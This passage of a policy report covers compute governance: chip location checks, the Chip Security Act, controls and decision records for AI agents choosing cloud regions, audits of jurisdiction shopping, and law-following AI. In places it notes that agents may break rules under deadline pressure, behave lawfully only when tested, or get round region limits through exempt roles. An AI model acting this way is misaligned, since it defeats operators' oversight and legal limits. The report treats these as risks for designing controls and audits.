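Timing checks are cheap compared with the chips they would cover. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even $12.5 million a year is an eighth of what Indosat reportedly paid for the servers in Jakarta that INF Tech used.

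CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. But the simulations compared only two methods and can't show how smugglers would respond.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Customers can use it to monitor their chips across several data centres, and it can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) explains that the software is free and also uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with a chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a location check based on communication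 delays between chips and its own servers, starting with its Blackwell chips.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers are unlikely to install the software on those chips, but a provider that had to account for all its chips would find it harder to pass some to smugglers.

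CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a chip company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. Nvidia's plan to use its own servers would leave regulators relying on Nvidia's word instead of the cloud provider's.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

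According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply with the bill through timing, inspections, or their own written statements about where the chips are. If they chose statements, the law would add little to what regulators can prove.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for a basic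 check.

Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches" that could disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill expressly does not require kill switches or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under the bill, BIS could therefore learn that a chip had moved but would still have to investigate and prosecute in the usual way.

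In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates thought such measures were more likely to pass after news that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The bill, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

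### What the Frankfurt lender could prove

If the lender rents a whole machine, it can already gather good evidence that the machine is near Frankfurt, as long as there are enough measuring points nearby and the provider allows the test. If the chip supports attestation, the lender can also show that its program ran on that chip. It would have to combine the two checks itself, and the evidence that they work together comes from small experiments.

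If the lender's agent calls a hosted model, as most agents do, the lender must trust the provider about where the chip is and whether that chip ran the job. As evidence, the lender has a log, a contract and perhaps an auditor's report. The provider could attach a signed statement from the chip and a recent timing result to each answer, but the lender cannot produce either itself.

Neither timing nor attestation can prove that the agent ordered the job. The provider's log shows that the request carried the lender's credential, but not who used it. Giving each agent its own credential would narrow down who could have sent the request. But only the lender's record of the agent's decisions could show whether the agent chose the region or followed a setting.

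## How can an operator limit and record an agent's choice of place?

An operator can block its agent from certain regions and record how the agent chose among the others. Cloud providers enforce the blocks once the operator sets them up. The operator has to build the record itself, because a provider sees only the request the agent sends, not the options the agent rejected.

### Limits set in the cloud account

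A company with several AWS accounts can use one policy to refuse requests from all of them to regions outside a list. The sample policy in AWS's *General examples* permits only Frankfurt and Ireland. If the Frankfurt lender adopted it and its agent tried to rent a machine in Mumbai, AWS would refuse the request regardless of the agent's reasons.

The sample policy exempts about 40 services and operations, mostly administrative ones, because AWS runs its global services from Virginia and a complete ban would block them. Renting machines isn't exempt, so these exemptions are of little use to an agent looking for chips. But the policy also lets two named administrator roles ignore the limit, and an agent running under either role could use any region. An agent with enough rights could also escape the policy by removing its account from the company's group of accounts, though another of AWS's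 sample policies prevents that.

AWS also describes a policy that makes the credentials of a single user or role work only in some regions. The lender could give Frankfurt-only credentials to the agent that reads loan applications, and credentials for more regions to a research agent that handles no personal data.

Google's customers can set a similar list of permitted locations. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict resource locations*, the list applies only to new resources, so a machine the agent had already started in Tokyo would keep running. The list doesn't cover global resources, and changes to it can take up to 15 minutes to take full effect. Google also warns that the list doesn't commit it to storing data in a particular place, since any such commitment depends on the contract.

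An administrator can permit a whole group of locations instead of naming each one, and Google adds new locations to its groups over time. Group names can be misleading. The European Union group excludes London and Zurich, the Europe group includes both, and the low-carbon Europe group includes Zurich.

A list of regions can miss global requests to hosted models. On Bedrock, these requests are marked "unspecified", so an administrator can also refuse any request with that mark. AWS points out that the block still holds if a colleague later grants access by mistake, because an explicit refusal overrides any permission. Google Cloud's *Restrict endpoint usage* describes a setting that refuses requests to a service's global endpoint but allows requests to its regional ones.

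Each of these settings applies only within one provider's cloud. If the lender's agent has credentials for four clouds, the lender needs four sets of limits, and a gap in any of them lets the agent compute somewhere the lender meant to prohibit.

### Checks, approvals and budgets

Tools such as SkyPilot start from a job file, so an operator can have a program read the file before launch and reject any job that names a forbidden region or no region. Rejecting jobs with no region stops the software from picking the cheapest machine anywhere by default. The check is useful only if every job has to pass through it, so the agent shouldn't have credentials that let it use the provider directly.

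When an agent starts hundreds of jobs, a person can't sensibly approve every placement, but can review the much rarer ones that involve a new provider or country. To prevent accidental shutdowns, an AWS sample policy refuses requests to shut down machines unless the user has signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. An operator could attach the same condition to requests outside the usual regions, so that the agent couldn't make them alone. The person approving the request should see what data the job uses, which contract covers the new place, and how much money the move would save.

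A spending limit can make an agent more likely to choose an unlawful region. In the earlier example with three regions, a job cost $2,600 in the only lawful region and $1,800 in the cheapest. If the operator capped spending at $2,000 and set no regional limit, the agent could finish the job only by breaking the law. The operator therefore needs to work out what the job costs in the permitted regions before setting the budget.

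### Limits, instructions and penalties

An operator could instead tell the agent in its prompt to stay in the EU, or train it with a penalty for leaving. Both are easier to set up across several clouds than a limit at each provider, but they leave the final choice to the agent.

| Control | If the permitted region is full | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced by the provider | The job waits or stops | Exempt roles, old machines, other providers, or a wrong list |
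| Instruction in the prompt | The agent may wait, ask or go elsewhere | The model disregards it, or other software picks the place |
| Penalty in the objective | The agent goes elsewhere if the saving exceeds the penalty | The penalty is too small, or training doesn't detect the breach |

An instruction works well when nothing competes with it, but in the purchasing test described earlier, many models broke the rule once the prompt mentioned weak enforcement and a deadline. An instruction also affects only the model, so if a router or a global endpoint picks the country, the request can leave the EU even when the model follows its prompt.

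A fixed penalty fails on large jobs because the saving grows with the size of the job. In the three-region example, the cheapest region costs $0.80 less per GPU-hour than the lawful one. A penalty of $500 outweighs the saving only on jobs under 625 GPU-hours. The operator could scale the penalty with the job, but it would still have to guess the largest price gap the agent will find.

A limit outside the agent is the best of these options, at least for rules that allow no exceptions. Nannini and colleagues take a similar view of security, treating restrictions on an agent's privileges outside the model as part of complying with the AI Act. Instructions are still useful for stating preferences and for explaining the limit, so that the agent doesn't spend hours trying to get around it. Google writes each refused request to an audit log, and a long run of refusals would be a good reason to look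 at what the agent is doing.

### Failover and outside tools

A limit can also block services the operator meant to allow. Bedrock's US profile for one Claude model can forward a request from Virginia to Ohio or Oregon. If the customer's policy permits only Virginia, the request fails when Bedrock tries to forward it. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* therefore tells customers to permit every destination in the profile. The agent could then rent machines in Ohio and Oregon too, unless the permission applies only to requests made through the profile.

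Google's App Engine, which runs web applications, can fail in a similar way. Google Cloud's *Services that support restricting resource locations* warns that App Engine may be unable to add machines during busy periods if it needs a location the list forbids. Google advises customers to test a new limit on unimportant projects first. An operator that skips this test may discover the problem during an outage, when the quickest fix is to remove the limit.

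The operator's cloud settings don't cover outside tools. Chizhik uses "hop" for each step that sends data to another tool, region or supplier. In his example, an agent starts in the EU, calls an American ticketing service, processes text in a third region and writes the result to a customer database. Monitoring software may copy the prompts somewhere else, and each supplier may have subcontractors.

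Before the agent starts, the lender can decide which tools may receive each class of data, and it can strip out names before the data leaves. For subcontractors, it has to rely on its contracts. Chizhik suggests recording three real runs and labelling every hop with its region and class of data. He predicts that at least one path will be missing from the company's privacy assessment. Nannini and colleagues consider a full inventory of an agent's external actions and connected systems the basic task in complying with EU law.

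### What a decision record should hold

An auditor needs a list of the options the agent rejected, as well as the provider's log, to find out why a job ran where it did. The table shows a record for one training job, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job and data | Train a document sorter; no personal data |
| Options seen | Frankfurt: $1,100, half-hour wait. Dublin: $1,060, two-hour wait. Mumbai: $900, no wait |
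| Legal limits applied | EU only, from the list approved on 1 December 2026 |
| Choice | Frankfurt, chosen by the scheduler |
| Stated reason | Lowest cost, counting delay at $30 an hour |
| Place the provider reported | Frankfurt |

With waiting times included, Frankfurt costs $1,115 and Dublin $1,120, so the choice of Frankfurt matches the stated reason. If the record omitted those times, the scheduler would appear to have overpaid by $40. The record also shows that the legal limit cost about $215, since the scheduler would otherwise have chosen Mumbai. The date of the approved list matters because the list may change before anyone investigates.

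The log entry for each choice of location should record whether the agent's model, a scheduler or the provider made it. If the model chose, the auditor should treat its stated reason with caution, because a language model can produce a sensible explanation that had no influence on its decision. The prices and waiting times in the entry should come from the software that fetched them, not from the model's account.

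For a hosted model, the options are the destinations the profile allowed at the time. These can depend on where the request starts. For one Claude model, a request from Ohio could go to three regions, but one from Oregon could go to only two. The operator can look up a profile's destinations with an AWS command and save the result with each record. The final entry has to come from the part of AWS's log that records the destination, because AWS stores the log in the source region even when it processes the request on another continent.

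EU law already requires some of this. Under Article 30 of the GDPR, an organisation's records must name the countries outside the European Economic Area to which it transfers personal data. The records have to describe kinds of processing, not each request, but the lender can't name the countries if it never checks where a global endpoint sends its data.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Lenders covered by EU financial law keep these logs with the records that law already requires. These duties will apply to loan assessment from December 2027. Neither article mentions where a computation ran, and Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the European standards that would specify what to log were still drafts. They also conclude that a high-risk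 agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A series of decision records would show one kind of drift, in which an agent slowly moves its jobs to new countries although its settings stay the same.

Keeping more records creates a privacy risk. Chizhik recommends deleting detailed traces quickly and keeping a separate archive of what the law requires. A record of the agent's decision can go in the archive because it has to include only the class of data, not the data itself, such as a loan application.

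### Telling shopping from saving money

An auditor can test whether an agent chooses a region for its low price or its weak rules by offering it two providers with the same price, speed and reliability, and changing only the description of the law. For example, only one provider might have to verify customers and report large training jobs. An agent that chooses based only on cost should pick each provider about equally often.

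An auditor could adapt a legal experiment to test what influences an agent's choice of provider. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that other researchers had devised for 61 American federal judges, who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The test varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened, and which party deserved more sympathy. Each factor had two versions, which made eight cases, so the researchers could see which facts changed the ruling. An auditor could similarly vary which provider has the weaker rules, whether the prices are equal, and whether the job is urgent.

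In the experiment on judges, changing the court's state changed both the content of the legal rule and its flexibility, so the two effects were hard to separate. An auditor would have the same problem if the provider with weaker rules were always in Singapore, because the agent might be reacting to something else it knows about Singapore. Swapping the descriptions between the two places in half the trials solves this, but a capable model may notice that a description doesn't match the country's real law. Using invented countries avoids the mismatch but makes it more obvious that the choice is a test.

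Suppose the auditor runs 200 trials with both providers charging $1,000, and the agent chooses the one with weaker rules 124 times. An indifferent agent would choose it about 100 times, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 experiments. The auditor then raises that provider's price in steps of $10. An agent that chose only on price would switch at the first step. If this agent becomes indifferent only when the price reaches $1,030, it behaves as if the weaker rules were worth $30, or 3% of the original price.

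The agent might still be trying to save time if it expects identity checks to cause delays. The auditor can tell the agent that both jobs would start immediately, and repeat the test with a legal difference that wouldn't slow the job, such as copyright liability. If the preference disappears in the repeat test, the agent was probably avoiding delay.

Suppose the agent chooses the weaker rules only 104 times out of 200. The result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 59%, which includes indifference but also a modest preference for either set of rules. Narrowing the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 2,400 trials. Even then, the agent might have recognised the test and behaved differently. The test would also miss a preference learned from experience with particular providers, because it varies only the description of the law. A result for one prompt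 also may not hold when an operator asks for compute "without the paperwork".

The auditor can also use decision records to run a rougher test on real choices. The test looks at cases where two permitted places had nearly the same price and delay, and checks whether the agent usually chose the one with weaker rules. Real places differ in many other ways that could explain such a pattern, so finding one would be a reason to run the controlled test.

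### Agents built to obey the law

None of these controls restrains an operator who wants weaker rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in high-stakes settings, especially government, the law should require the use of agents that refuse illegal orders, even from their operators. Such an agent could still move a job abroad to avoid a law, as long as the move was legal.

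O'Keefe and colleagues argue that models can read statutes and cases directly, so programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers imagined. They suggest enforcing the requirement that agents obey the law partly through other software and hardware. Government AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent that had no proof it had passed a test of obedience to the law, and chips could block uncertified agents from running.

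Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can keep agents obedient to the law. An agent may behave lawfully during tests and differently once nobody is checking, so it might be certified for only appearing to comply. She also argues that an agent trained on the wording of a law will look for the nearest option the wording doesn't forbid. Training it to respect the law's purpose would require value judgements, which relying on law was meant to avoid.

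In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) accept much of this but think legal methods can help. Courts already have ways to work out a law's purpose, and professional rules forbid lawyers from making abusive claims. Developers could train agents on both, and testers could look for failures that standard tests miss. Kolt and colleagues present obeying the law as a minimum that other safety measures should build on.

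An agent that follows every rule strictly could also cause trouble. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that automatic compliance would give force to rules that authorities seldom enforce and legislators never expected to apply so widely. For example, an agent that took the strictest view of the GDPR's transfer rules might refuse to send data to places that most lawyers would allow.

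### Whose law should the agent follow?

Kolt and colleagues list several laws that could apply: the law where the servers are, the law of the developer, deployer or user, or the law of the people the agent's actions affect. If the Frankfurt lender's agent uses a Californian company's model on a machine in Virginia to assess an applicant in Paris, the candidates include the laws of Virginia, California, Germany and France.

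The law of the server's location is a poor basis for an agent's duties if the agent can choose the server, because it could change those duties by moving. The law of the place where the deployer or the affected people are avoids this problem, because the agent can't move them.

An agent could avoid choosing among the candidate laws by following all of them, but they can conflict, as an American order for data and the GDPR sometimes do. An early informal version of the proposal, *Law-Following AI 1*, proposed only that an AI obey a defined set of laws, so somebody must define the set. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should do this. If users decide, an operator who wants weaker rules can choose a lenient country's laws.

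Models can apply the rules courts use to decide which law governs a case. In Posner and Saran's test, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. But Posner and Saran told the model which state's court was hearing the case and gave it the precedents and both sides' arguments. The lender's agent would first have to work out which country's rules to start from, often from only a region's name and a price. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt could predict how a court would rule, but a German court and an American one may disagree.

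In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system outside the model that registers each agent to an identifiable person or company and checks each action against the law in force at that moment. For the lender, this could keep the list of permitted places up to date and tie it to the lender instead of the server. Somebody would still have to draft the legal terms and decide which country's law they contain. Blycha and colleagues list drafting as one of the system's limits and say that how well the system works in practice is an open question.

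## Would computing move to avoid regulation, and could common rules prevent it?

Regulation could lead companies to build new data centres abroad, or customers to send their jobs to foreign data centres that already exist. Building takes years and billions of dollars, while an agent can send a small job abroad in seconds. People who warn that regulation will drive computing abroad often don't distinguish between the two.

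### What keeps compute where it is

Most AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone there, and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The EU had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A customer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few companies to choose from, wherever it wants to run them.

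Access to power matters more than tax or electricity prices when companies decide where to build, according to a financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The model covers a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over 12 years. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over that time. The table shows how much of this value various setbacks would remove.

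| Setback | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because the owner can't rent out chips that have no power. The time from approval to running chips is typically about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Some developers are reportedly going to Belgium because Germany's grid is congested. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. Their timeline for the Emirates also doesn't account for the war in Iran.

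If the model is roughly right, an AI law would affect where companies build mainly by delaying them. A year's delay costs about $1.5 million a day. The highest estimate cited earlier for bringing an AI system into line with the AI Act, €400,000, is less than the cost of eight hours of delay, and the data centre's owner usually wouldn't pay it. But a law that made the owner wait three months for a licence would cost the owner as much as the tariff.

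A country could lose much of its share of AI computing power within a few years just because companies built elsewhere, even if they moved no existing machines. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If the total in use grew at the same rate, three-quarters of it 18 months from now would come from chips that haven't been installed yet.

### Training spread over many sites

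The largest training runs no longer need to take place in a single building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training across several sites "distributed" if one organisation coordinates them, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the computers and nobody is in charge.

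Large companies use distributed training partly because getting enough power in one place is hard. They still need big data centres and fast cables between them, both of which a government can easily find. If the sites were in different countries, the developer would probably have to comply with the copyright law of each country where it copied the training data.

Decentralised training over the ordinary internet would be harder to regulate, but slow connections are the main obstacle to doing it. At typical home upload speeds, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the simplest way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers get around this by letting each computer work alone for longer before it shares its results, and by compressing what it sends. This makes training less efficient, and going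 from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips.

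Distributed training runs could reach legal thresholds much sooner. The largest so far used about 6 × 10²³ operations, a seventeenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. At 20-fold annual growth, such runs would reach that threshold in about a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could also use distributed training to avoid rules that cover only large clusters. It recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

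Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* points out that generating training data and running practice attempts for reinforcement learning are easier to distribute across locations than the initial training of a model. An agent's separate requests to a finished model are even easier to distribute.

### Would splitting a job take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would make structuring (splitting training among providers to stay below the threshold at each) impractical for frontier models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If a government sets the threshold just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would have to use more than ten providers to avoid crossing it.

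The fewest providers a customer needs is the smallest whole number greater than

*C ÷ T*

where *C* is the compute the job needs and *T* is the threshold at each provider. The table applies this to several jobs. The two training runs use 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American executive order that Heim and colleagues were discussing.

| Job | Compute needed | Threshold at each provider | Fewest providers |
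|---|---|---|---|
| Next-generation model | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 11 |
| Model just over the threshold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 2 |
| 2,100 H100s at once for a Chinese company | 2,100 chips | About 760 chips | 3 |
| 10,000 agent jobs the size of SkyPilot's trial | 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 1 |

The argument works well for the next-generation model. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, each of the 11 providers would have to supply about 29,000 H100s for 90 days. The total, about 320,000 chips, is roughly 7% of the AI compute that the five largest companies didn't own at the end of 2025. Enough chips exist, but each provider would need to have its share free at the same time, and the developer would have to link the chips without anyone noticing.

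A compute threshold works less well against a developer content to stay behind the frontier. The developer can stay under it by splitting the training of a model just over the threshold between two providers. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less compute each year, and lowering the threshold to account for this would bring more ordinary customers under the rules.

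The argument doesn't work for small agent jobs, because it relies on the slow links and awkward logistics that make it hard to split a training run, and independent jobs avoid both. Even if 10,000 of these jobs ran in one place, they would use less than 2% of the threshold.

These smaller uses add up to a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Oversight designed around frontier training would therefore miss most of the world's AI computing, though much of that is harmless.

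### How strongly would computing respond to regulation?

Heim and colleagues warn that if one country regulates alone, providers and customers may move to places with lighter rules. The country would then lose business and oversight, and the riskiest projects would end up where monitoring was weakest. But in 2024 they had no evidence of how large this effect would be, and they called for research on the elasticity of the compute market.

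Elasticity here means the percentage change in the computing done in a country divided by the percentage change in the cost of computing there. Suppose a new rule makes computing in Germany 10% more expensive. If customers then do 2% less of it there, the elasticity is −0.2 and Germany can regulate without losing much. If they do 40% less, it is −4 and the rule mostly drives computing away. Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth without a measured value.

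Others have predicted that companies will leave, but they have not measured it. United Nations University says developers "might move" to countries with fewer restrictions, and gives no figures. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can register huge, easily tracked ships in countries they rarely visit, AI systems will be even harder to hold in place. But a ship can change its flag without moving, and a company can book profits in Ireland while its factories stay where they are. A computation has to run on physical chips, so it can go only where somebody has built a data centre. The comparison with ships fits an agent's small jobs better than new data centres, because small jobs can use foreign machines that are already running.

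The best-measured evidence that computing responds to regulation comes from export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It separately estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

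This shows that some buyers will go to great lengths to get around a ban. It is weak evidence that a company would move if it could keep computing at home by filling in a form or paying 10% more. The Chinese companies that rented chips in Jakarta and Osaka were in a similar position to the smugglers' customers.

### The contest between governments and companies

A government that sees companies avoiding its law can change the law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game played in turns. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade, a term that here includes moving abroad. If companies evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending the law to foreign conduct that affects its citizens. Companies can then leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

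Companies can see the government's reply coming, and this affects their first move. Suppose compliance costs *c*, moving costs *m*, and the government extends its law abroad with probability *p*. A company that moves pays *m* for certain, and has to pay *c* as well if the law follows it. Leaving aside fines and lost customers, moving is cheaper only if

*p < 1 − m ÷ c*

If compliance costs $10 million and moving costs $8 million, a company should move only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that it will have to comply anyway. If an agent can move the work for $100,000, moving makes sense as long as that chance is below 99%. These figures are invented, but they show why how rarely companies relocate may be a poor guide to what agents will do.

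Many laws, however, already account for such a move. The AI Act covers output used in the EU wherever the machine is, and Yew and colleagues cite a view that this may be an attempt to eliminate regulatory arbitrage opportunities. In such cases *p* is already close to one, and the company gains nothing from the agent's low moving costs.

Extending a law abroad works only if the government has leverage over the people it wants to reach. The EU's leverage comes from its market, and the United States' comes from its cloud companies and its influence over chips. Even this leverage has limits. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of data-centre projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. A small country with few customers and no large cloud company has little leverage.

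Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways the contest could turn out worldwide:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some avoidance.
- They agree on common rules.
- One large market sets the standard for everyone. After the EU required USB-C chargers, for example, Apple adopted them worldwide.
- Each country insists on its own system, and companies have to build separate products or leave.

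Lancieri and colleagues consider common global rules unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect countries to guard their independence over compute infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where they see an economic benefit. That outlook is discouraging for a treaty on compute but leaves room for agreements among allies.

### A task force for compute

One model for such an agreement is the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar body for compute, which would help countries share information and align their rules and enforcement. A customer turned away by a provider in one country would then face much the same checks in another.

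Their proposal also addresses a likely objection from allies, who may not want American companies reporting on their citizens. A provider could report to the customer's own government, as long as that government shared some information with the United States. If the Frankfurt lender's computing required a report, AWS would send it to the German authorities instead of the Commerce Department.

The comparison with banking has two weaknesses. Nearly every government wants to stop terrorists and organised criminals from moving money, but some doubt that AI is dangerous and would welcome the investment that lax rules might attract. Banking controls also have a mixed record. Nussbaum, who expects AI regulation to copy them, admits that efforts against money laundering "have not been overwhelmingly successful". He expects whistleblowers and journalists to expose many of the worst abuses.

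A task force would help most with agents by setting a minimum standard for identity checks, since an agent would have little reason to learn to prefer lax providers if checks were similar everywhere. The standard would have to cover small providers and resellers as well as large companies, because an agent needs only a few chips and could get them from one careless seller.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

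Countries that gain from lax rules need a reason to join a common system of rules. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which a country can buy advanced chips only if it adopts the agreed oversight. A similar threat already exists in finance, where a country that ignores the task force's standards risks losing full access to American banks.

The United States and its allies could carry out this threat because they control the manufacture of the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A country cut off from new chips would also fall behind quickly. If the world's total AI compute doubled every nine months, a country that started with 4% of it and added none would have 1% after 18 months.

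But the chips already in that country would keep running, and an agent's small jobs don't need the newest ones. Smuggling would weaken the threat further. Heim and colleagues add that the approach could hurt the American chip industry, and that it depends on the United States and its partners staying ahead. The November 2026 rule on remote access already contains a version of the threat, since BIS may lower the export status of governments that tolerate evasion. But the rule serves American security policy, and other countries had no part in writing it.

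### Recognising each other's checks

Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's approval instead of repeating the checks. United Nations University proposes this for AI systems that meet common technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. Developers would record how they trained, tested and monitored each model in "governance passports" that auditors could check. The university compares its proposal to the standard shipping container and to the Basel Accords, which brought countries' banking rules closer without creating a world regulator.

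If every country accepted every other's certificates, it would be cheaper to follow the rules in many countries at once. Small companies would benefit most, because they can't afford lawyers for each country. But this could also encourage developers to get certified in whichever country issues certificates most easily.

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the same in every member state, but Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies have captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. If they are right, common rules are not enough, and countries also need a way to challenge a certificate or a decision they don't trust.

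### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

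None of these aims concerns where a computation runs, who rents the chips, or how providers check their customers. The Compact could still reduce jurisdiction shopping by developers if countries agreed on similar duties to report incidents and allow outside checks. It would do much less about an operator whose agent looks for a provider that doesn't check its customers.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very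 tight timetable. Even if the G20 agrees, its frameworks are usually non-binding guidance for governments.

### The case for letting rules compete

Some jurisdiction shopping may be healthy. If customers go elsewhere because a country's identity checks cost more than the computing jobs they want to run, its government learns something useful about the rule. Different rules also let governments compare results. Lancieri and colleagues call one version of this "benign fragmentation" and think it can work well if compliance is fairly cheap and companies don't need to operate at a huge scale.

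*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments decide what results they want and private regulators compete to achieve them by different methods. A company would choose one or more of these regulators to gain access to the countries that accept them. The United States and China wouldn't have to agree on technical standards, and a country could use data from a regulator's work elsewhere to judge whether the regulator's methods met local goals. Companies might choose the laxest regulator, so governments would have to check results and expel regulators that failed.

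Common rules can also preserve mistakes. Heim and colleagues want governments to keep reviewing compute thresholds as algorithms improve, but a threshold written into a treaty would be hard to change once dozens of countries had signed. Large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves, and Lancieri and colleagues regard weak worldwide rules written to please industry as the greatest risk. Heavy obligations on providers could also favor large companies by making it harder for small providers to compete.

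Privacy is another serious objection, because shared oversight would give governments new reasons to ask what foreign customers are computing. Governments already use the powers they have. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. They suggest limiting what providers report and encrypting jobs so that even the provider can't see their contents.

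The argument for competition between jurisdictions is weakest when the people a rule protects are not the ones choosing where to compute. A developer can train its model in another country to avoid copyright law, but the photographers whose pictures it copies have no say in the move. Similarly, a company's departure doesn't show that a safety rule was bad if the rule protected people in other countries from cyberattacks.

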